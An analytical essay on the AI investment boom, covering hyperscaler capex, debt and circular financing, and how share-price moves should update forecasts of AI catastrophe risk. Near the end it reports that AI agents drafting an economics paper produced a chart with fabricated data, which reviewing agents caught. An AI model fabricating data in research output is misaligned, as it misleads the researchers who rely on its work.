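# What AI investment booms and bubble signals reveal about catastrophe risk

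## The AI investment boom and the two questions it raises

The AI investment boom is the rapid growth in investment in artificial intelligence since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of this investment is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case chips, data centres and power supply. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. They use some of this computing capacity themselves and rent out the rest, including to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

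The boom also shows up in valuations, or what investors think companies are worth. A listed company's valuation is its share price times its number of shares. A private company's valuation comes from its latest round of venture funding, in which investors buy new shares in a young firm. If they pay $1 billion for 1% of the firm, its valuation is $100 billion, although the round raised only $1 billion.

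In principle, a company is worth the cash it will earn for its owners, with later cash counting for less. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the amounts expected in each future year, and r is the discount rate (the annual return investors require), the value is C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + …. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. At 7% it is worth about $51, so a higher discount rate can cut a valuation by about a sixth even if nobody's expectations of the business change. A bubble is a period when asset prices are well above the value that expected future cash flows would justify. Nobody can observe those expectations directly, so investors can disagree for years about whether there is a bubble.

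Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, reports that share prices had risen 130% on the technology-heavy Nasdaq index and 90% on the broader S&P 500 since ChatGPT's release. Investor sentiment had worsened by the end of October 2026, when Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day, and AI shares fell sharply in November.

People who study AI catastrophe have two reasons to follow this money. AI catastrophe means that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. AI timelines are a forecaster's probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as a 30% chance that by 2030 AI can do everything a human AI engineer does. If investors spend a trillion dollars a year based on their beliefs about AI, a forecaster might learn something about timelines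 from a sudden change in that spending. The competition it funds might also be dangerous in itself.

### The size of the boom

Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported for Fortune that Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capex in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added the plans of Alphabet ($195–205 billion) and Meta ($135–145 billion), for a total of $720–740 billion. His earlier instalment of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* series (2026) counted $416 billion for 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect a substantial rise in 2027, and the brokerage Jefferies forecasts $1.04 trillion for the four companies that year, according to NDTV Profit. Analysts have been poor at forecasting this spending. A Barron's analysis in Mint (2026) found that they had raised their 2027 estimates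 for these companies and Oracle by an average of 183%, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade.

Forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on whose spending they include. The rating agency S&P expects six companies to spend more than $1.3 trillion, according to Gibson (2026), *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. The six include Oracle and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion that year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast of more than $1.5 trillion from the research firm TrendForce, which covers nine companies, four of them Chinese. Gartner, another research firm, counts AI infrastructure purchases worldwide, and Business Standard's *AI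 infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* gives its forecast as $2.4 trillion.

The figures differ even for the same four companies in the same past year. Bloomberg's figure for 2025, which appears in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), is $359 billion, $57 billion less than Fitzgerald's. Leases probably explain part of the gap. According to *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, Amazon reports only the cash it spends, while Microsoft and Meta include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warned in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, that company capex totals also include ordinary spending unrelated to AI and leave out much of the data-centre capacity that hyperscalers rent.

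As a share of the US economy, the boom has passed the dot-com peak. Jefferies puts investment in software and information-processing equipment at 5.35% of GDP in September 2026, against 4.46% in December 2000. That category includes office computers and photocopiers but excludes data-centre buildings, so it is only a rough measure of AI investment. The British railway boom of the 1840s was probably larger relative to the economy of its time. Economic historians usually put railway investment at about 7% of national income in 1847.

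The share of US economic growth that comes from AI is harder to measure, mostly because of imports. GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. On Knightley's broadest definition, technology investment accounted for 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and on a stricter one, 44%. After he subtracted net imports, the share fell to 36%, and he settled on "around a third".

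The Federal Reserve economists' estimates for the first quarter of 2026 are close to that, at about 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points of growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). One quarter earlier, imports had cut the contribution from 0.75 points to 0.14. In the third quarter of 2026, AI spending and imports nearly cancelled out, as the economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Jefferies has a much higher share, 67% over the four quarters to September, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates unless its analysts didn't subtract imports. The opposite mistake, counting only the imports, is also common. The headline of Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, which has AI imports lowering US growth by 1.5 points, omits the AI spending that added to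 growth.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | $416 billion | Platformonomics |
| Same four companies, 2026 (company plans) | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Same four companies, 2027 (forecast) | $1.04 trillion | Jefferies, in NDTV Profit |
| US investment in software and information-processing equipment, September 2026 | 5.35% of GDP | Jefferies, in NDTV Profit |
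| Same measure at the dot-com peak, December 2000 | 4.46% of GDP | Jefferies, in NDTV Profit |
| British railway investment, 1847 | about 7% of national income | usual historical estimate |
| Share of US growth from technology investment, year to mid-2026, after imports | about a third | Knightley |

### How companies pay for it

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for their data centres with cash from their existing businesses in advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services, but that cash no longer covers the spending. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing power, to spend over $800 billion in 2026, compared with the $644 billion they generated after dividends in the twelve months to June. Free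 cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, has therefore shrunk. Fitzgerald's total for the big four over the latest twelve months is $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in.

Borrowing fills much of the gap. The five big hyperscalers (the four plus Oracle) issued about $277 billion of bonds in 2026 up to 11 November, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch cited in *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German survey of the market. The same figures show $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Lenders have started to charge more. A Meta bond from November, due in 2056, paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, about 0.9 points more than a similar Meta bond had paid in April.

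Moody's put the five companies' debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026, and found a further $2.8 trillion of commitments that this figure mostly omits, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not yet begun. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market, often finances such arrangements. For instance, an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy AI chips and lease them to SpaceX for about $40 billion. Meta will own only a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings once they are ready.

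The hyperscalers have also turned to selling shares, which is unusual for companies this rich. Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion in June 2026. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* reports that Meta announced share sales of up to $97.5 billion in October, of which it plans to sell $60 billion gradually from 2027.

This change in funding affects what we can infer from the spending. When a company builds with its own spare cash, its capex mainly reflects what its managers believe about AI. Once it borrows, the pace also depends on interest rates and on how willing bond buyers and private credit funds are to lend, and those lenders don't need to have an opinion about what the next model will be able to do.

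### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier funds its own customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is the main example. It owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which buy Nvidia chips and rent out the computing power. It also gives customers guarantees, which make it easier for them to borrow and so order more chips. The Standard's *Nvidia's web of AI bets* describes a promise to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's capacity if nobody else wants it, and a guarantee of up to $105 billion linked to an OpenAI data centre. Nvidia has taken part in 121 funding rounds in 2026, compared with 13 in 2022, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026).

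Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends financing the company's customers because, he says, AI developers are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars to get started. Michael Cusumano of MIT thinks this is a sensible use of Nvidia's profits, since running its own data centres would put it in competition with its biggest customers. But an order paid for with the seller's money is weak evidence that anyone else wants the product. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, contrasts a purchase by CoreWeave using Nvidia's money with one by Microsoft that ultimately serves a paying business.

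Probably only a minor part of the boom is directly circular in this sense. Nvidia is putting $3 billion into Meta's share sale, which is small next to the roughly $50 billion of Nvidia products that Meta agreed in February to buy. The bank UBS, whose forecasts Asianet Newsable summarised, attributes about 8% of AI capex to neoclouds and 80% to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. The indirect part is harder to determine, because hyperscalers build partly to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which themselves depend on investors, including Nvidia. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, is reassured by the two developers' fast-growing revenue, which she reads as proof that people will pay for the service. Revenue from outside customers is the better thing to watch, because a chipmaker's investments cannot create it directly.

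### Evidence about AI, or a cause of danger

The AI investment boom raises two questions. The first is whether surges and pullbacks in investment are evidence of what AI can do. Soto and colleagues note that a marked slowdown in building could mean that companies have all the capacity they need, that they now expect lower returns, or only that financing has become harder to get.

UBS lists several developments that would make it reconsider its spending forecasts, and they have different implications for AI progress. If ever larger investments stopped producing matching gains in capability, AI progress would be slowing. If better algorithms sharply cut the computing power that models need, capable AI would be getting cheaper and might well arrive sooner. If credit became scarce, the cause might have nothing to do with the technology. A forecaster who sees only the fall in spending cannot tell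 which of these caused it.

Some recent changes in AI investment figures had mundane causes. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Kommersant links part of the third-quarter jump in US data-centre imports to buyers trying to beat a tariff on solar components and related goods, due on 4 December. Gartner attributes some of the growth in server spending to more expensive memory chips, which raise the total without adding computing power.

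The causal question is whether commercial racing makes catastrophe more likely at any given arrival date. Racing pressure is the incentive to develop faster or spend less on safety because a rival may otherwise win. Suppose that AI overtakes the best human experts in 2032 in two possible worlds. In one, a single developer is three years ahead and can spend a year on testing. In the other, five developers are within weeks of each other, and each has borrowed heavily against next year's revenue. The risk may differ between these worlds even though the timeline is the same, which is why the date has to stay fixed.

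The companies are competing over capacity. Meta is spending heavily on chips and data centres to compete better with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but that the opportunity did not allow that. Capital spending figures cannot show whether this competition leads any company to test its models less carefully.

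The two questions can have different answers for the same event. If a rise in interest rates made AI shares fall sharply, the fall would not be evidence about AI capability, but it could still change the race between developers, either by driving out the weaker ones or by pushing the survivors to release products early for the revenue. Apart from both questions, investment can also make advanced AI arrive sooner by paying for computing power.

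## When a market movement is evidence about catastrophe

A 20% fall in AI shares over a month should change a forecaster's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe only if the fall depends at least partly on how fast AI is progressing, and the pace of progress affects the risk. Share prices are only loosely connected to progress because they also depend on discount rates and on who profits from AI.

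### Why the same fall can have different causes

If a company's cash grows at a constant rate g forever, the present-value formula simplifies to C/(r − g), where C is next year's cash and r is the discount rate. Suppose an AI company will earn its owners $4 per share next year, and that amount will grow by 4% a year after that. If investors require a return of 8%, a share is worth $4/(0.08 − 0.04) = $100. The value falls to $80 if they start to require 9%, or if they still require 8% but now expect growth of only 3%. The price drops by 20% in both cases, but investors have changed their minds about the business only in the second.

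In the late 1980s the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller worked out how to split actual price changes into these two parts. Campbell (1990), in *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns*, writes the split as:

hₜ₊₁ − Eₜhₜ₊₁ = (Eₜ₊₁ − Eₜ)[Δdₜ₊₁ + ρΔdₜ₊₂ + ρ²Δdₜ₊₃ + …] − (Eₜ₊₁ − Eₜ)[ρhₜ₊₂ + ρ²hₜ₊₃ + …]

Here h is the return on the share after inflation and d is the dividend, both in logarithms, and Δd is dividend growth. Eₜ is what investors expect at time t, so Eₜ₊₁ − Eₜ is how much they revise their expectations from one period to the next. ρ is a number slightly below 1. The left side is the surprise in the return. The bracket with the dividends is news about cash flows, and the bracket with the future returns is news about discount rates, since the return investors expect is the discount rate they apply. The bracket with the future returns has a minus sign because, if dividends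 stay the same, investors can only earn more in future by paying less today.

The derivation starts from the definition of a return, which depends on today's price, next period's price and next period's dividend. Campbell and Shiller replaced the exact formula with a linear approximation and solved it for today's price. They then substituted the same expression for next period's price, for the price after that, and so on.

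In monthly data for the whole US stock market from 1927 to 1988, Campbell attributed a third of the variance in unexpected returns to dividend news and a third to discount-rate news. The last third came from the two moving together, since bad news about dividends tended to arrive when investors were raising the return they required. A one-percentage-point rise in the expected return was associated with a loss of 4–5%. Cash-flow news usually matters more for a single company than for the whole market, because firms' good and bad news partly cancel out in an index.

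Discount-rate news consists of changes in real interest rates and changes in the extra return that investors want for taking risk. *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026) estimates how much each contributed to the share-price reaction to surprise moves in US monetary policy between 1979 and 2012. Real interest rates accounted for only 8% of the reaction, the extra return for risk for 59%, and expected dividends for the other 33%. The estimates are imprecise (the range for the 59% runs from 19% to 108%), but they suggest that a central bank can move share prices mostly by changing investors' willingness to hold risky assets.

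The method also assumes that prices cannot grow faster than dividends forever. According to *The inverse Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process for parsimonious financial price modeling* (2023), it fails completely in a bubble that breaks this assumption. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) therefore counts the hope of reselling to someone else as a separate reason for high prices. If that hope disappears, prices can fall without any news about AI or interest rates.

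Even with good data, it is hard to say why a particular stock moved on a particular day. *Choosing News Topics to Explain Stock Market Returns* (Glasserman, Krstovski and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which past prices, accounting data and measures of news together explained 0.45% of the variation in same-day returns for S&P 500 companies. Glasserman and colleagues' own method, which sorts news articles by topic, does much better, but they still call the amount it explains very small.

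Revenue forecasts that differ almost fourfold could explain the same valuations of AI developers. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) calculates the revenue that would justify OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic's of $965 billion in May. If investors require a 15% annual return, and a mature developer keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as cash, the two companies need a combined $2.79 trillion of annual revenue in ten years' time. If investors require 10% and the developer keeps 40 cents, they need $733 billion.

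The discount rate affects the result more than the cash margin, Peterson's other assumption. Lowering the rate to 10% cuts OpenAI's required revenue from $1.32 trillion to $571 billion, while raising the margin to 40% cuts it only to $797 billion. A small change in the discount rate matters so much because about three quarters of the calculated value comes from cash that arrives after year ten.

### How much of the value AI companies keep

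Cash-flow news is not the same as news about AI either. A developer's cash depends on how much value its AI creates and on how much of that value it keeps. If A is the value created in a given year and s is the share that reaches the company's owners, the present-value formula becomes:

V = s₁A₁/(1+r) + s₂A₂/(1+r)² + …

Suppose the $4 per share in the example above is 10% of the $40 of value that customers get from the company's models. Now suppose the models improve, so that customers get $50 of value, but rivals catch up and force prices down until the company keeps only 6.4%. Its cash drops to $3.20 per share. With the discount rate and growth unchanged, the share price falls from $100 to $80, even though the AI is 25% more valuable to customers.

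NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that US innovators after the Second World War kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations. He calculated that if internet and computer companies could have kept 90% of the gains from fast productivity growth, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in the stock market between 1995 and 2000. At the historical rate, it should have risen by about $400 billion. Dot-com investors may therefore have been roughly right about the technology but greatly overestimated how much of the gains these companies would keep.

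Consumers seem to be getting most of the value from AI chatbots too. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50 in March 2026, though the median was only about $11. That average adds up to $172 billion a year across the country, while consumers worldwide paid about $14 billion for the tools in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The answers are hypothetical, and the $14 billion leaves out business customers, who probably matter more to developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from over $5 billion in August 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, according to Peterson.

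Peterson also points out that the profits may go to companies that own something the developers need, such as factories or distribution networks. A shift in profit from OpenAI to its customers or suppliers would lower OpenAI's valuation without making its models any less capable or dangerous.

### Why higher extinction risk can lower share prices

A share pays nothing if its owner is dead, so an investor who becomes more worried about human extinction has no reason to pay more for AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline.

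The model's investors fear a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total output by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. AI shares do well when this happens, so investors buy them as insurance. With no extinction risk, AI shares trade at 10.4 times their dividends if the annual chance of a singularity is 0.1%, and at 26.5 times if it is 1%. If each singularity also has a 20% chance of causing extinction, the 26.5 drops to 20.5, because the shares are worthless to investors after extinction.

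In Chen's model, a fall of about 23% in AI shares could mean that investors have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction per singularity from zero to 20%, or that they have lowered their estimate of the annual chance of a singularity from 1% to slightly under 0.8%. A forecaster who treated every fall in AI shares as good news about safety would be wrong in the first case. The numbers depend on Chen's assumptions about household losses and risk aversion.

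### Updating on a fall in share prices

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In its odds form, the odds of a hypothesis after an observation equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI progress is stalling. The forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% if progress is stalling and 20% if it is not. The overall estimate is therefore 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%.

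AI shares then fall sharply. The forecaster thinks a fall like this had a probability of 0.6 if progress is stalling and 0.3 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of stalling double to 2:4, a probability of one third. The new estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 20% = 15%.

A market crash that makes headlines for weeks therefore lowers the estimate by two percentage points. To halve the estimate to 8.5%, the crash would have to be about 13 times more likely if progress is stalling than if it isn't, which is true of few market events.

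If a crash would lower the estimate, the absence of a crash has to raise it. In the example, a period without a crash has a probability of 0.4 if progress is stalling and 0.7 if it isn't, so observing such a period raises the estimate from 17% to about 18.1%. Anyone who would worry less after a crash should therefore worry slightly more while prices hold up.

The forecaster can usually also look at AI itself. Suppose new models do well on direct capability tests, a result ten times more likely if progress is not stalling than if it is. This cuts the odds of stalling from 1:4 to 1:40. A fall in share prices then doubles the odds to 1:20.

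| What the forecaster has seen | Chance that progress is stalling | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 17% |
| Share-price fall only | 33% | 15% |
| Strong test results only | 2.4% | 19.6% |
| Strong test results and the fall | 4.8% | 19.3% |

Once the test results are known, the same fall moves the estimate by only 0.3 points. This effect is called screening off, and it occurs when direct evidence leaves an indirect signal with little or nothing to add. If the tests settled beyond doubt whether progress was stalling, the fall would not move the estimate at all.

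The calculation multiplies the two likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the fall and the test results are independent once we know whether progress is stalling. If investors react only to the same published tests, the fall adds no information and its likelihood ratio should be 1. The ratio could be higher than 2 if investors know something the tests miss, such as that a developer's latest training run has failed or that big customers are cancelling orders.

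The ratio also depends on what else happened. If AI shares fall on the day that interest rates unexpectedly jump, and shares in other companies whose profits are far off fall just as much, the fall is about equally likely in either case. A fall confined to AI developers, on a day without other economic news, should get a higher ratio, though it may still reflect stronger competition between them.

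### Racing with the arrival date held fixed

The example above also assumes that the fall affects the estimate only as evidence about progress. But a boom or a crash might change how hard companies race.

Suppose AI will surpass the best human experts in 2032 whatever happens. A forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if the developers are in a strong race at that point and 15% if the race is weak. With a 60% chance of a strong race, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 15% = 21%. Because of a wave of new funding, the forecaster raises the chance of a strong race to 80%. The overall chance then rises to 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 15% = 23%.

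The increase in the probability of catastrophe is the change in the probability of a strong race (20 points) times the amount by which a strong race raises the probability of catastrophe (10 points), which gives 2 points. Investment figures can help estimate how likely a strong race is, but not how dangerous racing is. The total amount invested may be weak evidence about the race, because $100 billion that goes to one developer could put it so far ahead that the race weakens, while the same sum split among five could keep them level.

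### Counting the same evidence twice

Many forecasters base their AI timelines partly on growth in computing power, which investment pays for. If a forecaster assumed in 2025 that capex would nearly double in 2026, companies' reports that it did are no reason to change the timelines again. Only the difference between the actual figure and the forecast is new information. Even record capex can be lower than the forecaster expected.

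It is easy to make this mistake with related figures. When a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, the purchase appears in the hyperscaler's capex, in Nvidia's revenue and perhaps in a bank's estimate of AI investment. Suppose the forecaster from the first example thinks that high capex is twice as likely if progress is not stalling. Seeing high capex then raises the estimated probability of catastrophe from 17% to 18.3%. If the forecaster again doubles the odds that progress is not stalling when Nvidia reports its revenue, the estimate rises to 19.1%, even though the capex and the revenue reflect the same purchase.

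A forecaster can also count racing twice. The 21% in the second example already includes a 60% chance of a strong race. If the forecaster reads about competition between OpenAI and Anthropic and adds the full 10 points for racing, the result is 31%, which is higher than the 25% the same forecaster would give if a strong race were certain. Forecasters can avoid this error by checking how much racing they included in the original estimate. Someone who imagined several companies rushing to build advanced AI when making that estimate has probably included most of the effect.

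### What commentators infer from a bubble

Some critics of the AI industry think that the bubble and the fear of catastrophe both come from an exaggerated view of what AI can do. Jeremy Hsu's *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 2025, makes the argument about the bubble. It says that marketing has "vastly overrated" current AI, and it cites US Census data in which AI use by companies with more than 250 employees seemed to have peaked, and MIT research in which 95% of companies got no return from their pilot projects. The article does not estimate the risk of catastrophe.

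Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (spring 2026) that the likely AI crisis is financial, caused by people overestimating the technology, and that fears of extinction are speculative. His reasons are mostly about what AI can do. He argues that language models only predict text, so they will always make errors, and that AI agents built from them often repeat and amplify those errors. He also cites the lack of measurable productivity gains and a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%.

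If Scherer is right about the technology, AI is both overpriced and less dangerous than people fear. But overpricing alone would not show that AI is less dangerous, because shares could be overpriced if developers keep too little of the value or have borrowed too much, even while the technology keeps improving. Scherer thinks a crash is likely even if AI proves transformative in the long run, since many data-centre loans come due within a few years. In the first worked example, accepting that view would raise the probability of a market fall, given that AI progress has not stalled, from 0.3 towards 0.6, and the likelihood ratio would drop towards 1.

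Much of the capability evidence in these two articles is now out of date. The programming study tested tools from early 2025. The apparent peak in adoption has not held up well either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI had reached about 53% of the population within three years. Peterson cites OpenAI data showing that companies already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating roughly four times as much text with it by March 2026. Heavy use doesn't prove that the companies became more productive, so Scherer could still be right about productivity.

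Scherer's claim about agents holds up less well. Chen's July 2026 paper began as a page and a half of outline, which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned into a mostly complete economics paper, with proofs, code and data, in about five rounds. Other agents checked each draft and caught a chart with fabricated data and formulas that did not match the code, but they missed a false proposition that followed from a mistake in Chen's outline. The system made errors, as Scherer would expect, but it found and removed many of them.

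People who work on AI safety have argued since at least 2024 that a crash would be weak evidence, because so many things can cause one. Volatile shares often fall a long way, as Nvidia's did when they lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022. The second fall ended a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. High expectations make such falls more likely. Under Peterson's stricter assumptions, OpenAI's revenue must grow 49% a year for ten years to justify its valuation. Growth of 35% a year would still be extraordinary for a company of that size, but if investors came to expect only that and still required a 15% return, the valuation would fall by more than half under the same calculation.

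Some market falls come from fear that AI will be too capable. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributes part of a dip in February to a fictional scenario in which AI agents replace large numbers of office workers. Earlier sell-offs had followed worries about cheaper Chinese competition and about a bubble. The policy writer Anton Leicht says in *Bubble Politics*, "There can be a bubble on top of a very real phenomenon." A crash can still delay advanced AI by cutting off funding, as Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* argued in autumn 2025. Whatever set off the crash, forecasters should then lengthen their timelines because there is less money for computing power.

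Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, told the Guardian's Dan Milmo in January 2026 that there was a "clear possibility" of an unforeseen obstacle to progress (*‘We could hit a wall’*). This could cause a market crash, because many investors expect advances to continue at the current pace. He also called a stall unlikely.

Bengio's remark is about how likely a crash is if progress stalls, which is easy to confuse with how likely a stall is if there is a crash. In the first worked example, the probability of a crash if progress is stalling is 0.6, in line with his view, but the chance that progress is stalling, given a crash, is still only one in three.

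Results since he spoke make a stall look less likely than that. Chen had tried to produce the same paper with AI in April 2025 and found the long series of prompts it took "highly impractical". By July 2026, AI agents could produce a largely correct first draft in a few hours if a researcher gave them an outline and a set of tests. Their judgement was still weak, and they could not turn a good referee report into a coherent revision without detailed guidance. Chen's experience is only one case, but unlike November's fall in share prices, it is direct evidence about whether AI has hit a wall.

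## What company spending plans imply about AI productivity

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring people's beliefs from their choices. If managers pay $1 billion for a data centre and do not expect to lose money on it, they must expect it to earn at least $1 billion in present value. A company's spending plans therefore imply a forecast of how productive AI will be, even if the company never publishes one.

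*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works out this forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, wrote the paper with her brother Jonathan, who works at the hedge fund Point72. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment*, she says the large amount of real money going into AI prompted the work.

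### From $2,452 billion to a factor of 2.7

In the model, a company keeps adding chips and data centres until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to pay investors' required return and replace what wears out or becomes obsolete:

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity, r is the required return, δ is the share of capital lost each year, and α is capital's share of output, which the paper sets at one third. If r, δ and α stay the same, K has to rise in proportion to z. Managers who owned the right amount of capital and then doubled it must think productivity has doubled.

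The five companies' capex was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The paper's figures for 2026 and 2027 are $755 billion and $1,090 billion, which brings the 2024–2027 total to $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year, in which the companies only replaced old equipment. They also assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year, which corresponds to a four-year life. These assumptions imply that the companies started with 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital.

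Let m be the factor by which productivity rises. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of the old capital and expand the total from $620 billion to 620m. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Their total spending is then

620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25m) = 2,452

which gives

m = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The spending breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its level before the boom. If it has risen less, the companies lose money on their last investments. About $1.05 trillion of the $2.452 trillion adds to the companies' capital, taking it to $1.67 trillion. The other 57% of the spending replaces equipment. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, Brightman (2026) similarly estimates that more than half of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 replaces obsolete hardware.

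A forum post, *the biggest bet in history*, converts the result into dollars. To earn a 15% return and cover 25% depreciation on $1.67 trillion, the companies need about $667 billion of gross profit a year. With an 8% return and 15% depreciation, they need $480–500 billion. By comparison, the cloud businesses of Google and Amazon took in about $77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). That is roughly $307 billion a year before costs, and it includes revenue from services unrelated to AI.

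Some inputs are data and others are assumptions. Wachter and Wachter report the result for 15% depreciation, and the results for the other alternatives below follow from their equations.

| Input | Value used | Basis | Result with another value (instead of 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, 2022–2025 | $150–381 billion a year | Company accounts | – |
| Capex, 2026 | $755 billion | Company forecasts; analysts' figures for Microsoft | – |
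| Capex, 2027 | $1,090 billion | Wachter and Wachter's estimate | 2.4 if capex stays at its 2026 level |
| Depreciation | 25% a year | Assumed | 2.2 at 15%; 3.0 at 33% |
| AI's share of 2022 capex | 100% | Assumed | 4.4 if half was unrelated to AI and that half never grows |
| Required return | Same before and after the boom | Assumed | 2.2 if it fell from 15% to 10% |

The capex for 2027 makes up 44% of the total, and the companies can still cut it, but so far they have raised their plans. Jefferies' later forecast of $1.04 trillion for the four largest spenders is slightly above the $985 billion that Wachter and Wachter assumed for them. The assumption about 2022 matters most, because Amazon's capex that year included warehouses and delivery equipment.

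A lower required return can justify more building without any gain in productivity, just as it can raise share prices. The effect on building is smaller because AI equipment loses value so quickly that depreciation makes up most of its yearly cost. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Even a 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity adds only about 5% to GDP, because the sector produced roughly 3% of output before the boom. To get larger effects, the paper adds a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and an independent 50% chance of one in 2030.

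| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | GDP growth from AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

The growth figures are cumulative and come on top of ordinary growth. "Singularity" is only a label for two further booms and does not refer to the sudden jump in Chen's model.

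Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% annual chance of a further boom because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether one will happen. They did not derive it from spending data. Averaged over the three scenarios, AI adds about 26% to GDP, but this would fall to 8.5% if the annual chance were 10%, with exactly the same capex up to 2027.

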